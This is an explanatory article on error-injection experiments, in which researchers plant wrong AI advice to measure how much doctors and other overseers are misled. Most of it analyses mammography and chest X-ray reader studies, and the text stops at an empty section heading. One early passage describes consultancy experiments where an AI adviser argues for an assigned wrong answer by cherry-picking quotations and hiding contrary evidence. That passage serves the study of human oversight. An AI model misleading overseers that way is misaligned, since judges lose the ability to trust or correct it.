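# Giving overseers wrong AI help on purpose: what error-injection experiments measure

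## What it means to give an overseer wrong help on purpose

In an error-injection experiment, researchers deliberately give an overseer wrong help and count how often the overseer makes a wrong judgment after receiving it. An overseer is someone who must judge a case or an AI system's work and is responsible for the verdict. Medical researchers use the method to learn how doctors handle faulty software, and AI safety researchers use it to learn whether people can catch the mistakes of systems they are supposed to supervise.

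In the simplest case, a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside a category that she believes an AI system suggested. The category comes from BI-RADS, the standard system for classifying breast findings. Suppose the finding is benign and belongs in category 2, but the screen suggests category 4, which means suspicion of cancer. The researchers, not an AI system, chose the 4, and they know the right category. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues put radiologists in this position in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. A false 4 could send a healthy woman for a biopsy. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a category is not itself a diagnosis, but doctors use it to decide what to do next.

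The false 4 is an injected error, a mistake that researchers deliberately put into the advice or work an overseer sees. A natural error is one that an AI system makes without anyone intending it. To score either kind, researchers must know the correct answer, or ground truth, independently of the overseer and the AI. Sometimes they build that answer into the cases. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked medical students to prescribe for invented patients through simulated software. A panel of doctors and pharmacists advised on the scenarios. Each scenario contained exactly one medicine that was plainly unsafe for the patient, and the researchers chose the other medicines so that nobody could reasonably object to them.

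### Why researchers do not wait for natural errors

If an AI aid is wrong on 2% of cases, researchers need 600 cases to get an average of 12 wrong suggestions. With twenty readers, that is 12,000 readings, and about 11,760 of them come with correct advice, so they don't show how people handle bad advice. An experimenter who plants the errors can put 12 in a set of 40 cases, which requires 800 readings.

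Natural errors are also hard to find, because in ordinary work nobody knows at the time which suggestions are wrong. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the file shows that they agreed, and the cancer may come to light only between screening rounds. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge how a system performs across a population. The natural errors that are discovered early tend to be the ones somebody caught, so they are a poor sample for studying the errors people miss.

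Natural errors also tend to fall on hard cases. A blurred image, for example, can mislead both the software and the radiologist. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's and models' errors partly overlap in judgements about AI safety. When a radiologist fails on a case that the software also got wrong, the bad advice may be to blame, or the case may be hard. Injecting errors lets researchers separate these explanations, because they can choose at random which cases carry the wrong suggestion.

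Injecting errors makes an experiment less realistic. Twelve errors in 40 cases is an error rate of 30%, and people may treat an aid that is wrong that often differently from one that is wrong in 2% of cases. The invented errors may also look different from the ones real systems make.

### Three places for the error

In the mammography case, the error is in the advice about the scan, and the scan itself is unaltered. The radiologist can look at the scan for as long as the experiment allows. The experiment tests whether the radiologist can form a view from the image and keep it when the suggestion is different.

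Researchers can instead put the error into the work that the overseer is judging. Say a program should add up a month's invoices, and a researcher has altered one line so that it skips the last day. The overseer has no recommended verdict to resist, but has to find the fault, possibly among hundreds of correct lines and without any hint that one exists. A programmer who would recognize the error at once if shown the line may still miss it when reading the program. The researchers know about the bug they inserted, but the code may contain others. An overseer who reports one of those is right, but careless scoring would count the report as a false positive, meaning a report of a bug that doesn't exist.

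Researchers can also have an adviser argue for a wrong answer. In a consultancy experiment, they assign an AI adviser an answer to defend, right or wrong, and a judge who knows less must decide whether to accept it. For instance, the adviser may have read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it and the adviser's messages. An adviser assigned a wrong answer gives reasons for it, selects quotations that support it and leaves out evidence against it. The judge can't check the story, and must decide from the argument alone whether to believe it.

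These settings test different abilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, separates three conditions for monitoring a system well: the overseer has the relevant information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. Roughly, false advice about a scan mainly tests interpretation, an inserted bug mainly tests noticing, and consultancy withholds some of the information. Reliably rejecting false suggestions is therefore little evidence that a radiologist can find a fault no one mentions or judge a clever argument well.

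### The accuracy gap and its parts

The easiest figure to compute from such an experiment is the accuracy gap, which is the overseer's accuracy when the advice is right minus the accuracy when it is wrong. This gap nearly always overstates the damage done by wrong advice.

Suppose a reader judges 100 cases with AI advice that is wrong on 20 of them and right on the other 80. We also know how the same reader does on those cases without AI help, which is the unaided baseline.

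| Cases | Number | Right without advice | Right with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 20 | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | −30 points |
| Right advice | 80 | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) | +15 points |

The accuracy gap is 95 − 40 = 55 points. Wrong advice cost the reader only 30. To see where the other 25 come from, write A for accuracy with advice and U for accuracy without it, and put the kind of case in brackets. The gap is A(right) − A(wrong). Adding and subtracting both unaided figures changes nothing in the total, and the terms can then form three pairs:

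A(right) − A(wrong) = [U(wrong) − A(wrong)] + [A(right) − U(right)] + [U(right) − U(wrong)]

With the numbers from the table:

95 − 40 = (70 − 40) + (95 − 80) + (80 − 70) = 30 + 15 + 10

The 30 points are the reader's vulnerability, which is the accuracy lost through wrong advice compared with the reader's unaided accuracy on the same cases. The 15 points are the benefit, which is the accuracy gained through right advice, measured the same way. The last 10 are the difficulty difference. The wrong-advice cases were harder, so the reader would have done worse on them even without advice. So gap = vulnerability + benefit + difficulty difference. This is true by arithmetic, whatever the reader is thinking.

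A reader who ignores the advice completely still shows a gap of 10 points, all of it due to the difference in difficulty. A reader who copies every suggestion scores 100% when the advice is right and 0% when it is wrong. That gap of 100 points is made up of 70 points of vulnerability, 20 of benefit and the same 10 of difficulty.

An aid can still help overall when the gap is large. The reader in the table gets 78 of the 100 cases right alone and 84 with advice. If the vulnerability and the benefit stayed the same, the aid would improve the reader's accuracy as long as fewer than a third of its suggestions were wrong. But both might change, because people may adjust to how often an aid errs.

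Each part needs its own comparison:

- **Vulnerability:** readers judge the wrong-advice cases with the wrong advice and also with none.
- **Benefit:** readers judge the right-advice cases with the right advice and also with none.
- **Difficulty difference:** researchers compare unaided accuracy on the wrong-advice cases with unaided accuracy on the right-advice cases.

Researchers can also remove the difficulty difference, on average, by randomly choosing which cases carry wrong advice, or by showing each case with wrong advice to some readers and right advice to others. The gap then reflects only vulnerability and benefit, but measuring each separately requires an arm with no advice. Lyell and colleagues randomised which scenarios came with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts, so their design can separate the two.

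Researchers can do the same calculation with natural errors if they also collect unaided answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked people to answer the same questions with and without AI help, then split the questions by whether the model had got them right. That fills all four cells of the table. The comparison is less clean in one condition, where the help consisted of the model's two most likely answers, because the second could still be correct when the model got the question wrong.

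An easier way to get a baseline is to ask each reader for an answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then count how often readers switch to the AI's answer, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. But readers who have already given an answer may defend it, and may respond to the advice differently from readers who see it at the start.

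Many published measures don't include a baseline. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) defines over-reliance as the number of wrong final decisions on wrong-advice cases, divided by the number of such cases. For the reader in the table, that is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is twice the vulnerability. The reader who ignores all advice would still score 30% for over-reliance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, uses a slightly stricter measure, scoring a response as biased if it repeats the AI's incorrect suggestion. But a resident might have picked the same wrong category without the AI, and this measure doesn't distinguish those cases.

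Vulnerability and benefit also tend to rise and fall together, because a person who becomes more willing to accept advice accepts more of both kinds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates this general willingness, called response bias, from discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect. It estimates both from how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Making readers suspicious of all advice would lower the vulnerability in the table but also reduce the 15 points of benefit. Only better discrimination can reduce vulnerability without reducing benefit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

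The scheme applies most directly to advice about a separate case. It needs little change for consultancy, where the same question can go to one adviser who argues for the right answer and another who argues for the wrong one. The unaided judge has no adviser. If there are two possible answers and the judge cannot see the story, the unaided judge's baseline accuracy will be near 50%.

An unaided baseline is harder to set up for inserted bugs, because without the AI's code reviewers have nothing to review. Researchers can ask people to write the program from scratch, which comes closest to an unaided baseline, or give some reviewers the same code without the bug. Including the bug-free version is useful in either case, because it lets researchers identify reviewers who catch every bug only by rejecting all the code they see.

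### Automation bias, and two ways to be misled

The usual explanation for vulnerability to wrong help is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. An older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes the mechanism more specifically as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues built opportunities for both errors into the same scenario, in which faulty software raised an alert about a safe medicine but not about the unsafe one.

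Failing to search for information can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as well as errors of omission, but people can also follow wrong advice after searching. A student who drops a safe medicine after a false alert may never have opened the drug reference, or may have read the correct entry and dropped the medicine anyway. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made commission errors despite having looked at all the information they needed, an effect called "looking but not seeing". *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes a similar point from Skitka and colleagues, that automated cues seem to reduce the effort people put into both finding further information and thinking about it.

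Researchers who study complacency focus on how overseers check for mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system less often than one should, which leads to failures. An overseer can be complacent for months without harm if the system makes no mistakes in that time.

Both students above get the same score and add the same amount to vulnerability, but the first needs a reason to check and the second needs help weighing what the check turned up. Verdicts alone cannot distinguish these failures, so researchers also have to record what people do before they answer, such as which references they open, how long they spend on them, and where on the image they look.

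Even a well-measured vulnerability does not establish that automation was responsible, because people also take bad advice from colleagues. To isolate the effect of automation, an experiment needs another arm in which the same wrong suggestion appears under a human expert's name. Sánchez describes an experiment with physicians that made this comparison. Without such an arm, vulnerability measures how much wrong advice worsens the overseer's performance, regardless of where they think it came from.

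## Reader studies with AI advice written by the researchers

In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same set of medical cases. To measure the effect of wrong AI advice, researchers can write every suggestion themselves and tell the doctors that it comes from software. Doctors who believe this respond as they would to a real product, while the researchers control which cases get wrong advice and how wrong it is.

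### Ten right suggestions before the first wrong one

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms each into BI-RADS categories. The AI program looked like a working product. In screenshots that RSNA released, a reader loads a mammogram, the program appears to evaluate it, and a heatmap marks the areas that supposedly mattered. The reader can turn the heatmap off. According to Sánchez, the readers believed they were trying a newly developed AI.

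The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the next 40. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who have come to trust an AI may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them".

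The aid's first ten suggestions were all correct, which was misleading evidence of its accuracy. From the eleventh mammogram on, it erred on 30% of cases, and an aid with that error rate would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.028). An aid that errs on 5% of cases would do so about 60% of the time, so it was reasonable for a reader to conclude after ten cases that the system was excellent. Over all 50 mammograms the suggestions were right 76% of the time, yet the inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. All 27 readers saw the same opening run, so there is no way to tell how much of this trust came from it.

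| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These gaps are very large, but nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without advice. Dratsch and colleagues listed this as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The 80% and 20% accuracy figures both come from readings with advice, and for any one reader they come from different mammograms. News reports that describe accuracy as "falling" from 80% to 20% wrongly suggest a before-and-after comparison.

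The published figures leave open what the inexperienced group would have scored without advice. Three different guesses at that score all fit the figures exactly.

| Unaided accuracy on right-advice cases | Unaided accuracy on wrong-advice cases | Vulnerability | Benefit | Difficulty difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 55.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 30.2 | 29.7 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20 |

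With 30% of its suggestions wrong, the same aid lowers the readers' overall accuracy by about 13 points in the first row and raises it by about 12 points in the second. The experiment shows that the readers' answers depended heavily on the suggestions, at least if the 12 mammograms were not far harder than the others. It doesn't show whether the readers would have been more accurate without the suggestions.

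A related experiment gives some indication of the missing baseline. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, asked 92 radiologists to categorise both breasts in 15 mammograms (*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 2023). The researchers again invented the AI suggestions, and hid them behind a button that readers pressed in 84% of the tasks. Readers were right 78% of the time after correct suggestions, 28% after wrong ones, and 61% when they didn't look at the suggestion.

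If 61% were the readers' unaided accuracy on every kind of case, the 50-point gap would split into 33 points of vulnerability and 17 of benefit. This is only a rough guess, because the readers chose when to skip the advice. They may have skipped it mostly on cases they found easy, in which case their true unaided accuracy would be lower and the vulnerability smaller. Still, it suggests that even trained radiologists find it hard to put a mammogram into exactly the right category, and that the first row of the table above is too pessimistic.

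The missing baseline also makes it unclear whether experience helped readers resist bad advice in the Dratsch experiment. With right advice the three groups scored almost the same, and with wrong advice the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. But the very experienced readers might have done better on those 12 mammograms without any advice. If they would have scored 70% alone and the inexperienced readers 45%, for example, then wrong advice lowered both groups' scores by about 25 points. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, against 2.4 and 1.2 in the other groups. This suggests that experience matters, but less skilled readers would also make more mistakes without advice, and the very experienced group had only five members.

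### Adding a reading without advice

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, the first as a baseline. Each time, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays came from patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half came from patients whose CT scan, taken within two weeks of the X-ray, showed no nodule or mass.

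The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud over a video link. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen all the results. They were right for 78 X-rays and wrong for 12. Eight healthy patients got a false "Abnormal", and four patients with cancer got a false "Normal". The results were the same in all three sessions, and only their presentation changed.

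In two of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they said it would be deleted. In one of the two sessions where the result would be kept, abnormal results also came with a box around the suspicious region.

The researchers had readers assess the same cases first without help and later with wrong advice, so vulnerability is the error rate with the wrong advice minus the unaided error rate. This difference equals the loss of accuracy.

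| Session | Misses on the 4 cancers | Vulnerability | False alarms on the 8 healthy patients | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | | 51.4% | |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 30.3 points | 86.0% | 34.6 points |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 24.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 18.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |

Wrong advice made these radiologists less accurate than they were alone, which the mammography experiments could not establish. False alarms and false "Normal" results lowered accuracy by a roughly similar number of points, but accuracy started much lower on the healthy patients. Without advice, the readers were right about those eight X-rays only 48.6% of the time. In the session with kept results and no box, that fell by 34.6 points, a loss of about 71% of their correct answers, compared with about 31% on the four cancers. One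 possible reason for the difference is that following a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan, while following a false "Normal" may lead to a death. Another is that these eight X-rays already looked suspicious to the readers, so the advice confirmed what they suspected.

Bernstein and colleagues report that right advice improved accuracy in all three sessions, and put the figures in a supplement.

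#### Four cancers and five readers

The percentages are based on few readings. The researchers left out one radiologist, and in each session the other five made 20 readings of the four cancers and 40 of the eight healthy patients. The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of readings.

The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, are accordingly wide. For misses, the interval runs from 0.4% to 16.0% without AI and from 21.5% to 46.9% with kept results and no box. These don't overlap, so the increase in misses is hard to attribute to chance. For false alarms without AI, the interval runs from 19.4% to 82.3%, which is too wide to give a good estimate of how these radiologists would read other healthy patients. The abstract gives p-values below 0.05 for all comparisons with the first session,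 meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time, but the results section gives 0.052 for the rise in false alarms with a box. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, but some of these comparisons are close to the 0.05 threshold.

The differences between the three AI sessions are weaker still. Keeping the result in the file rather than deleting it went with more false alarms, 86.0% against 80.5% (p = 0.03), a difference of about two readings out of 40. The difference in misses pointed the same way but could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to leave a record of having disagreed with the AI, in case it turns out to have been right. This is plausible, and the effect could be stronger in a hospital, because the radiologists knew they could not be sued over an experiment. Confirming it would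 take many more cases.

#### The order of the sessions

The session without AI always came first and the session with boxes last. The order of the two middle sessions varied, and three of the five remaining readers started with "keep" and two with "delete". Showing the boxes last made sense because a box marks where the suspected tumour is, and a reader who remembered it would no longer be judging the X-ray afresh in a later session. The researchers also left at least a month between sessions, and the average gap was nearly four months.

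But with a fixed order, changes over time can look like effects of the advice. Readers may get better with practice or become more willing to order scans. The advice is still a much simpler explanation for the main finding, because changes over time would have to make readers worse on exactly the 12 X-rays with wrong advice and better on the 78 with right advice, in the same sessions.

The miss rate was lower with boxes than without them (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04), but by the time readers saw the boxes, they had already judged every X-ray three times. The four cancers had no box around them because the program had labeled them normal, so any benefit from the boxes was indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved readers effort, which left them more attention for images without one, but practice would also lower the miss rate.

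The same doubt applies to a newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they took a real AI's categories for 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of them by one step. Six radiologists read the mammograms first unaided, then with the AI, and then with the AI and heatmaps. When they saw the AI's category before deciding, they followed the altered one in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which fell to 17.8% with heatmaps. Some of those readers might have picked the altered category without the AI, so this rate does not measure vulnerability. A closer measure is how often readers who gave their own answer first gave up a correct one for the AI's wrong one. They did so in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), and heatmaps halved this rate too.

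Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided order effects by randomly assigning readers to groups. One group saw only the suggestion, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a chart of case attributes such as the shape and density of a mass. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors, although readers opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could.

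The two experiments in which the visual aid came last found that it helped, while the one that randomised it found no effect. Order may be the reason, but the heatmaps also differed. Rezazade Mehrizi's team had a senior radiologist draw them by hand. The Milan team's came from the real model. If the team shifted only the category, the heatmap still reflected what the model had computed, and a careful reader could have noticed that the two didn't match. When a real system errs, its heatmap comes from the same faulty computation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

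### The same case with right and with wrong advice

Researchers who cannot arrange an unaided reading can at least make sure that the wrong-advice cases are no harder than the others. A 2026 simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, does this by using two versions of every case. In one, the "AI" gives a cancer risk that agrees with expert opinion, and in the other, the risk is 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. The researchers randomly assigned 20 residents to two questionnaires, and a case with the right estimate in one had the wrong estimate in the other. Each resident judged the same 15 cases once, which gave 150 assessments with right advice and 150 with wrong advice.

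| Judgement | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gap (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS category | 72.7% | 62.0% | 10.7 points (−0.2 to 21.6) | 0.060 |
| Management (what to do next) | 84.0% | 67.3% | 16.7 points (6.9 to 26.5) | 0.008 |

With the difference in difficulty removed, each gap is the sum of vulnerability and benefit. Assuming that right advice did no harm, wrong advice therefore lowered the residents' management accuracy by at most about 17 points. The actual drop is unknown because no resident worked without an estimate.

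The average combines two groups with very different results. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with right advice and 45.3% with wrong advice, while those in their fourth and fifth years did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. The researchers describe the advanced residents as resilient to wrong advice. But with no difference in difficulty, the 1.3-point gap is their vulnerability and benefit combined, so right advice hardly helped them either. They did read the estimates, as their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. They had little use for the advice because they could evidently tell good from bad on these cases.

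The early residents' results also show that wrong advice can change how doctors manage a case even when they categorise it correctly. Across both groups, when residents put a case in the right category despite wrong advice, 19.4% of the time they still chose the management that the wrong estimate implied. A resident might recognise a mass as suspicious and then recommend waiting because the screen showed a low risk. An experiment that recorded only the category would have counted such cases as resistance to the advice.

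The gaps here are far smaller than those in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and counterbalancing the cases is only one possible reason. The residents read text reports instead of images, so the signs of cancer were already described in words. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the reports, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. The scoring merged the five BI-RADS categories into three groups, so confusing two categories in the same group did not count as an error. About half the estimates were wrong, and the residents did not see a series of correct ones first, which could have built trust. Some estimates were so far off that a trained reader would distrust them immediately. The residents also filled in an online form unsupervised, so they could have looked things up.

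### What researchers tell the readers

These studies depend on readers believing that the suggestions come from real software. If researchers told readers that they had falsified some of the suggestions, readers would look for the false ones, and the experiment would measure how well they detect planted errors.

Bernstein and colleagues gave the radiologists a cover story. They said that the study compared several AI programs for chest X-rays, with a new program in each session, and that the session without AI served as a control. To make the radiologists try hard, they also said that the department's vice chair of research would compare the radiologists' performance afterwards, but no such comparison took place. They explained the large number of abnormal images by saying that the X-rays came from outpatients aged 55 to 75 who smoked.

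The researchers truthfully told the radiologists that each program had an AUC above 0.85. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. For a program that only answers "Normal" or "Abnormal", the AUC is the average of the share of cancers it catches and the share of healthy patients it clears. The false program caught 41 of 45 cancers (91%) and cleared 37 of 45 healthy patients (82%), which gives an AUC of 0.87. Trusting it was therefore about as justified as trusting a real product with the same AUC, so the radiologists' errors are more informative than they would be if the researchers had falsely claimed that the program was nearly perfect.

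After the study, the researchers explained every deception to the radiologists and the reason for it. The six readers' initials in the paper match those of six of its nine authors, who presumably joined it after learning the truth. The readers were close colleagues of the people deceiving them, and radiologists elsewhere might have believed the story either more or less readily.

At the debriefing, one of the six radiologists reported not fully believing the cover story and suspecting that the experimenter was interested in the reader's behaviour. This radiologist had also not noticed whether results were kept or deleted. The researchers removed this reader's data, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people do when they believe they are working with an AI. But suspicious readers may also be the ones who check advice most carefully, and removing them would then make the remaining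 group look more vulnerable to wrong advice than radiologists in general. With only six readers, the paper would be more convincing if it also gave the results with this reader included.

Deceiving a doctor about an archived X-ray can't hurt the patient, though it can embarrass the doctor. Bernstein and colleagues used X-rays from 2013 to 2016, years after doctors had acted on them. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also say their experiment took place outside clinical care and affected no decision about a patient.

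Planting the same errors in live care could harm patients. If a false "Normal" had the effect that Bernstein and colleagues measured, between 18 and 30 more of every 100 patients with cancers like the four in their study would leave without the scan they needed. Researchers would knowingly cause this harm to patients who gain nothing from it. Asking patients for consent wouldn't make it acceptable, because few would agree to let researchers secretly give their doctor a false reading of their scan, and a doctor who knew of the arrangement would no longer be deceived. A hospital could reveal each planted error before the doctor signs the report, but then patients' safety would depend on that step never failing.

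This restriction leaves some kinds of medical work almost untested. In ultrasound, the operator keeps choosing where to look during the scan, so stored images can't fully reproduce the task. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

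### Choosing which cases get the wrong advice

Researchers who write the advice themselves have more control than they would with a real system. Bernstein and colleagues could keep all 90 results identical across three sessions and change only the box or the instruction about the file. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues could balance their eight wrong suggestions between too high and too low. They made six wrong by one category and only two wrong by two categories, because they feared that many large errors would make readers distrust the system. For a similar reason, they chose a 27% error rate, which gave them enough errors to study without arousing general mistrust.

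The same control lets researchers influence a study's result through their choice of cases. Bernstein and colleagues say they had to pick cases where they could plant a wrong AI result, and that the radiologists were more likely to get these cases right. They argue that this probably made the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice, since a radiologist who is sure of the answer resists bad advice.

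Their own figures support the premise for only one of the two groups. Readers without AI were right about the four cancers 97.3% of the time, but about the eight healthy patients only 48.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The conclusion is doubtful too. Easy cases make wrong advice less persuasive, but they also leave more accuracy to lose. A reader who starts at 97% accuracy can lose up to 97 points, compared with 49 for a reader who starts at 49%. Easy cases could therefore give a higher or lower vulnerability than hard ones, depending on which effect is larger, and researchers can find out only by planting errors in both.

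Choosing at random which cases get wrong advice would remove the researchers' influence, but it would sometimes label an X-ray with an obvious tumour "Normal", and one such error could make readers stop trusting the software. The resident simulation carried this risk because every case had a wrong version, and the advanced residents did rate those versions as untrustworthy.

Neither method selects the cases that real software gets wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers an eye-tracking study in which readers without AI caught a median of 71% of the breast cancers that a real system had missed, compared with 97.3% for Bernstein's readers on four lung cancers selected by a colleague. The images and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the cancers researchers pick for a false "Normal" can be much easier to see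 than those software misses.

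## Reader studies built on an AI's own errors

Researchers can take wrong advice from a real AI tool instead of inventing it. They run the tool on archived cases whose ground truth they know, pick out the cases it got wrong, and give readers a set that includes many of them. The errors are the tool's own, but readers see them far more often than they would in ordinary work.

AI misses so few cancers in breast screening that researchers who want to study these errors have little choice but to select for them. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 screening examinations, reports false negatives in 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the AI suspicion score required for an examination to count as positive. Even at the higher rate, researchers would need almost 12,000 examinations to find 14 cancers that the AI missed, so a test set full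 of missed cancers can't resemble ordinary screening. False positives are much more common, at 11% to 72%, so a test set can include many of them and still resemble ordinary screening.

### Cancers that the software missed

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham collected 14 such misses for an eye-tracking study, which the journal *Radiology* published in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an abstract of the same work, describes ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The tool scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100, and readers saw a mark, called a prompt, on every region that scored 10 or more.

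The tool had caught 26 of the 40 cancers in the set and missed 14. It had raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases and correctly passed the other six. Ground truth came from pathology or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they reported) fell from 71% without AI (10 cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). On the AI's 14 false alarms, their median specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) rose from 21% without AI (three cases) to 39% with it (five or six).

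The readers' vulnerability to the tool's misses was therefore 32 points, while its false alarms were associated with an 18-point gain. Averaging over both kinds of wrong advice would hide this difference. Adding the medians, a rough method, gives 13 right answers out of 28 without AI and 11 with it, a vulnerability of only 7 points.

The fall in sensitivity probably came from more than one or two careless readers. AuntMinnie reports a p-value of 0.002. The team used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each reader's scores in the two sessions. With ten readers, the lowest p-value the exact form of this test can give is 0.002, and that requires all ten scores to change in the same direction. If the team used the exact form, every reader found fewer of these cancers with the tool than without it.

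Researchers had seen the same effect more than twenty years earlier with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that also placed prompts on mammograms. In a UK trial, CAD made no net difference to how many lesions readers detected. But AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a further analysis of the trial's data, which found that CAD had both good and bad effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

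Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) followed this up in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They had 20 film readers judge 60 sets of mammograms with CAD, then had other readers judge the same sets without it to make sense of an unexpected result. When CAD missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it, a vulnerability of 25 percentage points.

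CAD can miss a cancer by placing no prompts on the mammogram or by placing them only in the wrong area. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) studied cancers that CAD had missed, including some of the second kind. A single figure for "missed cancers" combines the two, although a mammogram with no prompts may suggest that there is nothing to find, while a misplaced prompt gives the reader something else to look at.

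### What the eye tracker recorded

The Nottingham team tracked readers' eyes to see whether the AI changed how they searched, measuring fixations, which are pauses of the gaze on one spot. On the cancers the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without (p = 0.03). On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports it for the false alarms.

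These differences are small, at about 6% and 4%. The median reading time for a mammogram without prompts was 25 seconds, and in that time the difference in fixation rate comes to less than one fixation. Sensitivity on the same cancers, however, fell by almost half.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism", but this claims too much because an average rate of pauses doesn't show where anyone looked. A reader who pauses 11 times instead of 12 might miss a cancer if the missing pause would have fallen on it. Readers may equally have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how long readers looked at the cancer itself in each session.

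In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the team as saying that only false suggestions changed how readers searched. This is puzzling, because a reader who sees no prompt can't tell whether the tool has missed a cancer or correctly passed a healthy breast. If the absence of a prompt makes readers search less, it should do so in both situations. The difference is most likely because the set contained only six healthy cases without prompts, too few to reveal a change of a few percent.

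A narrower search isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Focusing on a few areas saves effort if the cancer is in one of them.

### When the unaided reading always comes first

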